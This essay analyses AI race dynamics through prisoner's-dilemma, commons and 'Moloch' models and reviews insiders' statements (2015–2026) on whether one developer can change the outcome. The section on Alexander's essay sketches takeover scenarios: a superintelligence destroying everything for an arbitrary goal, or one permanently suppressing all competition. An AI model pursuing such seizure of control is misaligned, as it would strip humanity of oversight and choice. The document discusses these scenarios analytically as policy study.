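# AI race models and insiders' belief that no single developer can steer the outcome

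## What is a multipolar trap, and which belief about AI is it meant to explain?

A small group of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, builds frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day. Some of their leaders and employees think it may end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have each put the chance at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. The teacher reports that many students, once they understand the case for that danger, first ask why anyone is still building the technology.

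In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that stopping or even substantially slowing down is "fundamentally untenable", because a rival would have the same systems almost as soon. By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, but Umoh (2026) noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the proposed limits depended on the whole industry acting together.

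Competition is the usual explanation for why people who are alarmed about AI keep building it. A developer that slows down loses its place to someone less careful, so all of them hurry, though all might prefer a slower race. Writers on AI call this a multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor does best by giving up something they all value, so that all end up worse off. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects examples from farming, science and politics. In AI, the trap is meant to explain insiders' fatalism, the belief that their own choices cannot change how AI turns out. Insiders are the people who build frontier AI or lead the companies that do, including their safety staff.

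### Two developers

The simplest model of the trap is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tested it on two colleagues in 1950. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess. By July 2026, the game was familiar enough in AI to appear in a news headline, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

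Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are racing to build the same very capable system first. Each chooses "careful" or "fast" without knowing the other's choice. A careful developer puts in more safety effort, meaning it gives up more time, computing power or speed to lower the chance of disaster. The figures that follow are illustrative.

A developer gains 100 points for being first. Two developers moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first, while a fast developer has a 90% chance against a careful one. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 100 points, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is 10% if both developers are careful, 20% if one is fast and 30% if both are fast. A developer's expected payoff is therefore its percentage chance of being first minus the percentage chance of disaster.

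| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 40, B gets 40 (risk 10%) | A gets −10, B gets 70 (risk 20%) |
| **A is fast** | A gets 70, B gets −10 (risk 20%) | A gets 20, B gets 20 (risk 30%) |

If B is careful, A gets 40 points by being careful too and 70 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets −10 by being careful and 20 by going fast. In both cases A gains 30 points by going fast, because the better chance at the prize adds 40 and the added risk takes away 10. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 20 points each, although each would get 40 if both were careful.

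The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form. T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting alone (70 here), R is the "reward" for cooperating together (40), P is the "punishment" for defecting together (20), and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (−10). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. The entry also notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so the result does not depend on suspicion or on a mistake about what the other side wants. A promise from B would not help either, unless something made B keep it, because A would still earn more by going fast even if it trusted B.

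The bottom-right cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone switches to being careful, its score drops from 20 points to −10. Both developers score higher in the top-left cell, but it is not an equilibrium because either one can gain 30 points by switching alone.

An externality is a harm that an action does to others and that the person acting therefore doesn't weigh when deciding. Pollution is the standard example. As Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, a factory's owner considers its production costs but not the harm its smoke does to the neighbours, so the factory produces too much. In the table, A's switch from careful to fast adds ten percentage points of risk. A and B each lose 10 points from that added risk, but A considers only its own loss. (B also loses 40 points because its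 chance at the prize falls, but A gains those.) The table includes only developers. If the disaster reaches other people as well, most of the harm from going fast falls on people who have no move in the game.

### Many players, and a race

With more players, the harm from each act is spread more thinly. The best-known example is the pasture open to all in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all of the gain, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage in total. The owner bears a tenth of that damage, so he comes out 0.8 units ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 unit and loses 2.

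Restraint by a few herdsmen does not last long in an open pasture. Hardin explains in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, that the selfish herdsman first gains an advantage over the considerate ones, and then some of the considerate ones see that they are losing out and join in. He was describing an "unmanaged" commons. His 1968 article proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as the remedy, with taxes as one model. For AI, the counterpart would be a limit that binds every developer at once, by agreement or by law. In the table above, a penalty of more than 30 points for going fast would make "careful" the better choice for both.

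"Multipolar" means that power lies with several parties and none can set limits for the rest, which is why such a remedy is necessary. A single owner of the pasture would bear the full 2 units of damage and so would not add the extra animal. With many owners, the outcome is what the Alignment Forum's *Moloch* entry calls "a bad Nash equilibrium". The entry gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with each other. They end up with no more money and less time for science, but anyone who opts out soon loses their place to someone who has not.

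A race differs from a pasture in two respects. There is a prize for being first, so a competitor who holds back forgoes a gain and also improves a rival's position. And the harm may come as one disaster that strikes everyone, including the winner and the careful. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, includes both features in a game between two countries. They compete to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first to develop it receives a payoff A and the other a payoff B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has less than an even chance of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss c from the added danger.

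This is a prisoner's dilemma if the gap between A and B is large enough. If c outweighs what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, it becomes an assurance game, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models states as players weighing a winner's advantage against a catastrophe "ruinous for all".

### Three claims inside one belief

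"We can't change the course of this" can mean at least three things.

1. Cannot stop it alone: if one developer or one person quits, someone else builds advanced AI anyway.
2. Cannot change the risk alone: nothing that one developer does makes a disaster more or less likely.
3. Cannot change it even together: joint action would fail too.

In the two-developer table, the first claim is true. At least one developer builds the system in every cell, and if A left the race, B would win it. The second claim is false because, when B goes fast, A's choice decides whether the risk is 30% or 20%. A would lose 30 points by being careful, which is a reason to expect that it won't be, but it could still lower the risk. The third claim is also false, because if both developers change course, the risk falls from 30% to 10% and each gains 20 points.

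A small change to the figures makes the second claim true. Suppose the least careful developer alone determines the risk, so that it is 30% whenever anyone is fast. A lone careful developer then gets −20 and its fast rival 60. The payoffs keep the same order, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but A's caution no longer reduces the risk while B is fast. Abraham and colleagues made this assumption when they had both countries lose the full amount c if even one accelerates, and they list it among the assumptions that later work might change. The second claim can therefore be true or false in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is true for AI depends on how disasters happen, for instance whether one reckless project is enough or each additional one adds to the danger.

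The same distinction applies to larger groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a public goods game in which players may pay into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. Each contribution leaves the payer worse off and everyone else better off. It contrasts this with a vote that needs a fixed number of supporters, where one more vote changes the result only if the count is one short. People are tempted to defect in both cases, but only in the vote can they usually say truthfully that taking part would have made no difference.

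The third claim is hard to reconcile with the trap that is supposed to support it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players must do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect. If the risk is 30% in every cell, care achieves nothing even when both developers take it, and mutual care yields 20 points, the same as mutual haste. The developers then aren't missing a better outcome, so there is no trap. Someone who thinks they are in a trap over safety therefore already accepts that joint restraint would help them.

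It is unclear whether the two players can reach an agreement, and whether it would include everyone who matters. Amodei raises the second problem in the January essay, where he argues that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democratic countries stopped. His argument adds a third player who goes fast whatever the first two agree.

Insiders can accept one of the three claims and reject another. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. Anthropic accepts the first claim by assuming that powerful AI is coming regardless. Its preference for safety-focused developers makes sense only if the second claim is false, since it would not matter who was at the front if no developer could affect the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that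 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. People who were sure of the third claim would have had little reason to sign.

### Explaining a belief and justifying it

A model of competition can help explain fatalism, the belief that no single developer can steer the outcome, by showing why insiders come to hold it. It can also help justify the belief by giving good reasons to think it true.

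Suppose a herdsman on Hardin's pasture says that one more cow makes no difference. He believes this because the cow brings in money, his neighbours all say the same, and a cautious cousin who kept a small herd went broke. Whether he is right depends on the condition of the pasture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few animals do almost no harm to a pasture with room to spare, and a pasture already far past its capacity has little left to lose, but between those two conditions each animal does damage. The herdsman's belief can therefore go from true to false and back to true while his reasons for holding it stay the same.

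Explaining insiders' fatalism and justifying it also require different evidence. To explain it, we would need to know when insiders came to believe it, whether the belief is stronger where competition is fiercer, and what else in their situation might encourage it, such as salary or colleagues' views. Justifying it would require facts about AI development, including how quickly rivals fill the gap a developer leaves, how much one developer's precautions lower the total risk, and whether an agreement could be made to last.

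A developer's conduct is poor evidence of what it believes about its own influence. Developer A in the table goes fast because doing so earns it 30 more points, even though it knows exactly how this affects the risk. An outside observer could not tell A from a developer that went fast while sincerely believing its choice made no difference.

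## What have people inside AI companies said about their power to change course?

This section looks at what insiders have said, since their conduct can't settle what they believe. Their statements date from a private email in 2015 to a petition that more than a thousand employees signed in July 2026. Almost all of these insiders accept that one company cannot stop AI by quitting, but hardly any say that a single company has no effect on the danger. By mid-2026, many were asking for joint action.

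### Stopping and steering, 2015 to 2025

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. The email came out through Musk's later court case against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it. Altman reasoned that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, according to the text reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people working on it would get startup-like pay. OpenAI launched that December.

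Stopping humanity from developing AI would take everybody, so Altman was making the first claim, that no developer can stop it alone. He was also making the third, that developers can't change the outcome even together, at least as far as stopping altogether goes. But trying to beat Google to it, like Anthropic's later "calculated bet", makes sense only if one developer can change the risk, which the second claim denies.

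Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, applied the same premise to his own past. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. In remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, which is the first claim. He doesn't seem to have found it fully convincing, since he called it an excuse and regretted the work anyway. He also said it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from using AI for bad things, which is closer to the third claim but concerns misuse, not the pace of development.

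In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that progress in the technology was "inexorable", but that people could still change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose and the way they release them. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. The essay calls for interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside an AI model, and it includes an example of one company steering others. Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and Amodei told competitors who didn't want that to happen that they should invest in it too, so in this case competition would increase safety effort.

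Amodei also thought some slowing down was possible if the United States had a lead of a year or two over China, because it could "spend" part of that lead on making AI easier to understand before going further. If the two countries reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be "essentially impossible". He thought export controls on chips could enlarge the US lead.

### "Fundamentally untenable"

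Amodei makes his most direct argument against stopping in his January 2026 essay. The argument takes up one paragraph near the end of the essay, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, put at 20,000 words.

Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, requiring only the right combination of data and raw computation, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He thinks its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. Even if the democracies agreed to halt, he argues, authoritarian countries would keep going. He doesn't see how anyone could convince them to stop, because the technology has too much economic and military value to them and there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt.

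The simple recipe supports the first claim, and the points about authoritarian rivals and enforcement support the third. Nothing in the paragraph supports the second, and elsewhere in the essay Amodei implies that it is false. He is encouraged that some companies have said they will pay "meaningful commercial costs" to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, and he would have little reason to welcome this if one company's precautions changed nothing.

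The recipe argument also proves less than it seems to. Raw computation requires chips, and Amodei's own plan depends on democracies being able to withhold them. He sees a path to a "slight moderation" in the pace. Democracies would hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and would use the time to build AI more carefully. A common legal framework would govern the race among their own companies. But if control over chips can slow down a rival that hasn't agreed to anything, it should also help enforce a deal with a rival that has, at least until that rival can make its own chips. Amodei doesn't consider this. He says he can't see how to convince authoritarian governments, which doesn't show that it can't be done.

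He is also pessimistic about American politics. Policymakers in the United States had largely rejected even the chip controls and regulation that Anthropic was asking for, and he blames the money to be made from AI, "literally trillions of dollars per year". The prize is so great, he writes, that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain AI at all, and he calls this "the trap". This obstacle is separate from foreign competition and would remain even if China dropped out of the race. It depends on what American politicians are willing to do, which can change within months.

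### Anthropic asks for a brake

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

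Favaro and Clark set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same circumstances and be able to check on one another. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead. Countries have built verification regimes before, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they took decades. Favaro and Clark conclude that none of this is "necessarily impossible in principle", so they cautiously reject the third claim.

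They also write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. "Much less" still leaves some effect. They add that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. This implies that a careful leader has influence, although people sometimes hear it as an argument that such a lab is powerless. If the risk rises when the leader stops, then its choices do affect the risk, but stopping, the obvious way to use that influence, may backfire.

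In January, Amodei cited the lack of enforcement as a reason that stopping was untenable. In June, his company instead treated enforcement as a research problem and promised to work on it.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. The magazine's article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, also pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, not long after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, argued that Anthropic had the share sale in mind and wanted people to talk about an option it didn't plan to take.

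The suspicion about Anthropic's sincerity is reasonable, because a company that promises to pause if everyone else does doesn't have to do anything until then. But the suspicion doesn't show whether a joint slowdown could work. Giansiracusa, an outsider, was far more fatalistic about that than the company. He gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Musk alone would prevent it, even leaving China aside.

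A better test of sincerity would be a step that the leading lab could take by itself. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed one in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but would give everyone else access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then by definition stand still, and complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but was describing what someone who does want one should do. The frontier would stand still only until a rival, perhaps with that model's help, overtook the leader. The new leader would then have to follow the same rule, so the proposal would eventually need everyone's agreement, but one lab could start without waiting for a treaty.

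### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that society may need a way to gain time. But each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace the whole frontier. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools.

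The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option later, with a third party to support it.

The sentence about competitive pressure describes an incentive, and it is easy to read more into it. A company under pressure not to slow down may still be able to do so, and the signers do not say that slowing down would achieve nothing. Axios put it more strongly, writing that the signers acknowledge that no lab "can afford" to ease off alone. Nolan reported experts' view that no company can "credibly" slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Both interpretations are plausible, but the 1,171 people listed on the site did not sign a claim that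 a company can't slow down alone.

Some of them went further in their own comments. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied all 70 comments that were public on the first day. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic makes the first claim outright: "We can't do this unless everyone does." Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no individual actor is "willing" to stop unilaterally. His comment is about motives and leaves open what would happen if one did stop. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, feels that competition constrains all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders think there is an uncomfortably high chance of things going terribly wrong.

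Swante Scholz, also at Google, comes close to denying the second claim. Scholz worries that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. If a company adds to the danger, it has some influence over it. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, writes that every individual has an impact and a responsibility.

Comments on the third claim range from hope to worry. Jeff Klingner of Google thinks coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all see that the others want to slow down too, which is how players think in an assurance game. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed for a similar reason and wants the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expects that American labs can coordinate and regards an arms race with China as a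 much larger threat. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, fears every path without a negotiated slowdown but doubts that the world can arrange one fast enough. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers careful planning to a reaction to a crisis.

None of the 70 calls joint action hopeless, as one would expect of people who signed.

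Altman's position, or at least his emphasis, had also shifted. In the week of the statement, he told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. This is compatible with his 2015 email, since someone can believe that AI is unstoppable and that its pace can be changed. But the email doesn't mention pace, and by 2026 pace was the main thing Altman and many of his competitors' employees wanted the government to help with.

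### How much the signatures show

The number of signatures kept growing after the first day, when Akrolsmir's copy had 1,134 names. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290, including Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company. The count had passed 1,300 by August 4, according to US congressman Gottheimer's statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

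The signatories were self-selected and unevenly distributed across companies. Of the first 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic, whose employees made up almost half of the signatories, had publicly asked for much the same thing eight weeks earlier, and its chief executive signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and its chief scientist and chief research officer both signed. Employees of those two companies were therefore not defying their leaders by signing. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, so some people evidently saw a risk in it. The list doesn't show how many employees read the statement and decided against signing, so we can't use it to estimate what share of insiders agree.

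The letter's wording was also designed to attract signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired how it does this, by asking for groundwork rather than immediate action, using "pacing" where earlier appeals said "pause", and leaving out the full scope of the threat. This allowed people with quite different beliefs to sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls what the industry is doing "insane and suicidal". A signature therefore shows that someone wants the option of a common rule, but it is little evidence of how much influence they think they or their employer have.

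Executives can benefit both from saying that no single company can change the outcome and from calling for a common rule. The belief that someone else would build the technology anyway helps them justify continuing to build it. A common rule would also restrict their rivals, and could preserve the current ranking while their own company is near the front. These interests don't make either belief false, but executives' public statements deserve less weight than the reasons they give. Altman's email is useful here because he wrote it privately, before he had an AI company to defend, although he was already proposing to start one.

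Employees who come to think that their own participation matters and does harm may leave, and any count of insiders then omits their views. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed in July, then announced in September that he was leaving so as not to contribute to the race. The article also described insiders who increasingly saw a race they couldn't safely slow on their own.

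Surveying a random sample of staff would avoid some of these problems. A May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, includes a survey of employees at frontier labs to find out whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge to stop work together. The answers would help in judging the third claim by showing how many would act if enough others did, but they would not show whether people think their actions change the risk.

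Anthropic has polled its own staff about their productivity, but not about their power to change course. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees across its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, as Anthropic reported in the June post. The same post quotes an employee who feels powerless, though over their own job rather than the race. On days when everything works well, the employee "can't help but think nothing I do matters", because AI does it all better and faster.

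Neither the proposed survey nor the poll directly measures how much control insiders think they have. To measure that, researchers would have to ask about the three claims separately: whether AI would arrive anyway if the respondent's company quit, whether the chance of disaster would rise, fall or stay the same if that company alone slowed down for six months, and what would happen to that chance if all the leading companies slowed down at once.

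## How does the "Moloch" argument work, and how far does it reach?

Alexander named this kind of trap in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay he posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on July 30, 2014, twelve years before Jon Wolverton of Google complained that competition was holding back safety work. The essay covers wages, arms races and cancer before it gets to AI, and its claim is much broader than anything in the two-developer table. Alexander argues that, given enough time and technology, competition will destroy everything people value unless something stops it.

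### A system that nobody runs

The name comes from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Ginsberg asks what "sphinx of cement and aluminum" ate people's brains and imagination. He answers that it was Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander pairs the poem with a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a parody of scripture. A man complains to a goddess that everyone is hurting each other, and she asks what is wrong with that if it's what they want. When he replies that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, she says, "Oh. Well, then stop."

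Alexander personifies the system as the demon Moloch to make it obvious that no person is running it. His first illustration is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate the rules, but each obeys because the others would kill anyone who didn't.

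The citizens of this country are in something closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, because if they all stopped at once, none of them would have a reason to start again. That makes the situation easier to escape. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply from about December 2015, imagines someone telling relatives over dinner that the system is nonsense. The relatives agree and don't kill the speaker, and the idea spreads from one family to the next. This works if nobody at the table is an informer. In a prisoner's dilemma, finding out that everyone else hates the outcome too would not be enough, because each player would still gain by defecting.

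### Fish farms and rats

In the general argument, competitors try to do well on one measure, such as profit. A chance arises to do better on it by giving up something else, such as decent wages. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse are driven out. Once every survivor has taken it, nobody has an edge, but wages are still low. Then another such chance arises, and the process repeats "until human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

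Alexander gives fourteen examples. In the first ten, he thinks competition is fierce enough to drive out anyone who holds back. In the other four, including education and science, he thinks it is milder and people only waste resources. But the first ten don't all work the same way. His fish farm example, for instance, works differently from his rat example.

A thousand fish farms share a lake. If the water were clean, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. A filter removes a farm's waste but costs $300 a month to run.

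| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | n/a |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | n/a | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, whatever the others do. If all the farmers disconnect, each earns nothing instead of $700, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. In Alexander's story, the farmers sign a pact, one refuses, and the rest gradually drop out because they envy his profits.

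The story is about failed cooperation, but its figures are more encouraging. A single filter costs its owner a net $299 a month and earns the other farms $999 between them, so it makes a difference even though no neighbour would notice the extra dollar. Even a partial pact would help its members. If 500 farms bound themselves to use filters while the other 500 polluted, each member would earn $200 instead of nothing. In this lake, any binding pact with more than 300 members leaves them better off than no pact.

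The rats live on an island that can feed ten thousand of them. At first they have time for art. Then one group gives it up to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Alexander gives no rates, so suppose 1% of the rats make no art at the start and leave 10% more surviving young than the artists do. After about 48 generations, half the rats make no art. After 100 generations, only about 70 of the ten thousand still do.

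This can happen without any rat being selfish or making a choice at all. Art would disappear even if every artist kept making it for life, because the artists leave fewer descendants. Since this is selection among competitors, it calls for a different remedy from the farmers' dilemma. A fine for polluting would change what a farmer wants to do, but persuading the artists to persevere would not save art unless something also kept the artless rats from taking over the island.

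An AI developer may face both problems. Going slower could mean earning less, which is the farmers' problem. It could also mean losing investors, staff and customers until the company no longer builds frontier AI, which is the rats' problem. The claim that a careful developer would be replaced is about selection. Whether it is true depends on how large an edge carelessness gives and how long a company can survive without it, since a company could come second for a few years and still stay in business.

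### Four brakes, and why technology wears them down

Alexander admits that life is much better than the argument suggests it should be, and gives four reasons. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more than they can eat, and for a while they don't have to compete. He thinks humanity is living through such a period, which he calls "the dream time", a phrase from the economist Robin Hanson.

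The second brake is physical limits. A slave owner who never lets his slaves eat or sleep soon gets no work out of them. The third is that many competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers, so it can't sacrifice quality or wages entirely. The fourth is coordination, which includes laws, guilds, traditions and students shunning cheats. It needs an agreement and a way to enforce it.

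Alexander returned to the value of spare resources in *Studies on Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). He imagines a planet of eyeless animals, where an eye needs three separate mutations and is useless without all of them. Each mutation means an animal needs 1% more food. If competition is so tight that 1% decides who survives, animals with one or two of the mutations die out before the third appears, although an animal with all three would outcompete the rest. Very fierce competition can therefore block even improvements that would win in the end. Similarly, a developer whose safety research slows it down today could lose to competitors before the research makes its products more reliable five years later.

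Alexander expects technology to weaken all four brakes. Drugs and tracking devices could get around the physical limits on how harshly an owner can treat slaves. Digital minds that can copy themselves would multiply until they used up any spare resources. Once robots do the work, companies no longer need to attract human workers, and people without wages don't matter as customers either. He is less sure about coordination, because the internet helps people organise but also helps them make trades that no government can trace or stop. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have more power than everyone else combined, so he thinks trying to coordinate with it would be useless.

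He also rejects the idea that one community could opt out. If it builds a "walled garden" and bans dangerous technologies, including strong AI, while everyone outside carries on, it can lose to the outsiders, join their race or spend more and more on its wall. Amodei used the same reasoning in January 2026 about a halt by the democracies alone.

### The gardener

Alexander sees two likely endings. A superintelligence might pursue some arbitrary goal and destroy everything else, or digital minds might compete until they have given up art, love and finally consciousness. To avoid both, he wants humanity to build a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and permanently suppresses all competition. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that a self-improving machine could get so far ahead that no rival would ever catch up.

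This ending is hard to reconcile with fatalism. If the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, whoever builds it has more influence than anyone in history, and the claim that no single developer can change the risk is false. The ending also gives a developer that trusts its own values a reason to hurry. Altman's 2015 email to Musk followed similar reasoning. A reader who accepts the whole essay could believe competition is ruinous and still decide to join the race.

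It matters whether a single gardener, or ruler, is the only way out of competition. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander suggests that a monarch escapes competition because he has already won it. Nintil replies that monarchs still compete with other monarchs, so the argument would work only for a ruler of the whole world. In the dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, a character named Carl complains that Alexander treats coordination as if it meant putting someone in charge. Carl compares coordination to engineering, and cites the limited liability company and free speech as inventions that took a lot of trial and error and let people work together without a single ruler.

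Carl invents his own culprit, blaming Mot, the Canaanite god of death, for every technology we don't yet have. His friend objects that no force is holding technology back; it is just hard to make. Carl answers that cooperation is hard to make too, and that discord is the normal state until people build something better. On this view, the lack of an AI treaty in 2026 shows that nobody has yet built the means to make one work, which is only weak evidence that nobody can.

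### Slightly less selfish people

Nintil's central objection is that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outcome changes if they are only 95% selfish. The fish farm example provides a rough test. Suppose a farmer values each dollar of his own at 95 cents and each dollar of anyone else's at 5 cents. Disconnecting his filter is then worth $284 to him, and he counts the harm to the other 999 farms as only $50, so he still disconnects it. He would have to be less than about 77% selfish to leave it running.

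But a little concern for others matters more when there are more victims. On a lake with 6,000 farms and the same damage to each, the same farmer would value the harm at $300 and keep his filter. An AI catastrophe could harm billions of people, so even slight concern for them might outweigh a very large private gain. That concern affects developers' decisions only if they think their own choices affect the risk. A farmer who is sure his filter does nothing for the lake has no unselfish reason to pay for it, so fatalism can remove a motive that might otherwise have helped.

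Nintil also proposes a solution that works for selfish farmers. They sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. No farmer can profit by staying out while the others are bound, because the contract binds nobody until everyone signs. But this gives every farmer a veto, which they can use to demand payment for signing. The contract also relies on a court, which makes it an example of Alexander's fourth brake. Companies in one country can use its courts, but governments would have to create most of what is needed to enforce an AI agreement between countries.

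None of this helps the rats, since selection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Nintil responds that real markets rarely select so harshly, and that rivals can stop competing. In early 2000, for example, Musk's company X.com and PayPal were competing so hard that many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks. Fearing a financial crash, the two companies negotiated an equal merger. Nintil takes the story from a book co-written by Peter Thiel, who was on the PayPal side, and concedes that it may be idealised.

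### Commons that their users govern

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described real communities that faced the farmers' problem and had looked after shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries, without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official collected the fines and kept half. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.

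These cases show that people who share a resource can avoid ruining it without an outside ruler, though Ostrom also included cases where they failed. The groups that lasted tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, and members who watched each other and punished offenders, lightly at first. Frontier AI has few developers, which should help, but monitoring may be harder. A fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, whereas Favaro and Clark of Anthropic warn that training runs are easy to hide.

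Self-government can also be harsh on outsiders. Chris Waterguy, commenting on Nintil's post, quoted an account of the fishery at Port Lameron Harbour in Canada, where local fishers claim more than thirteen miles of sea and defend it. Waterguy called this coercion. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with newcomers, who could gain by staying outside it.

### Has Moloch won?

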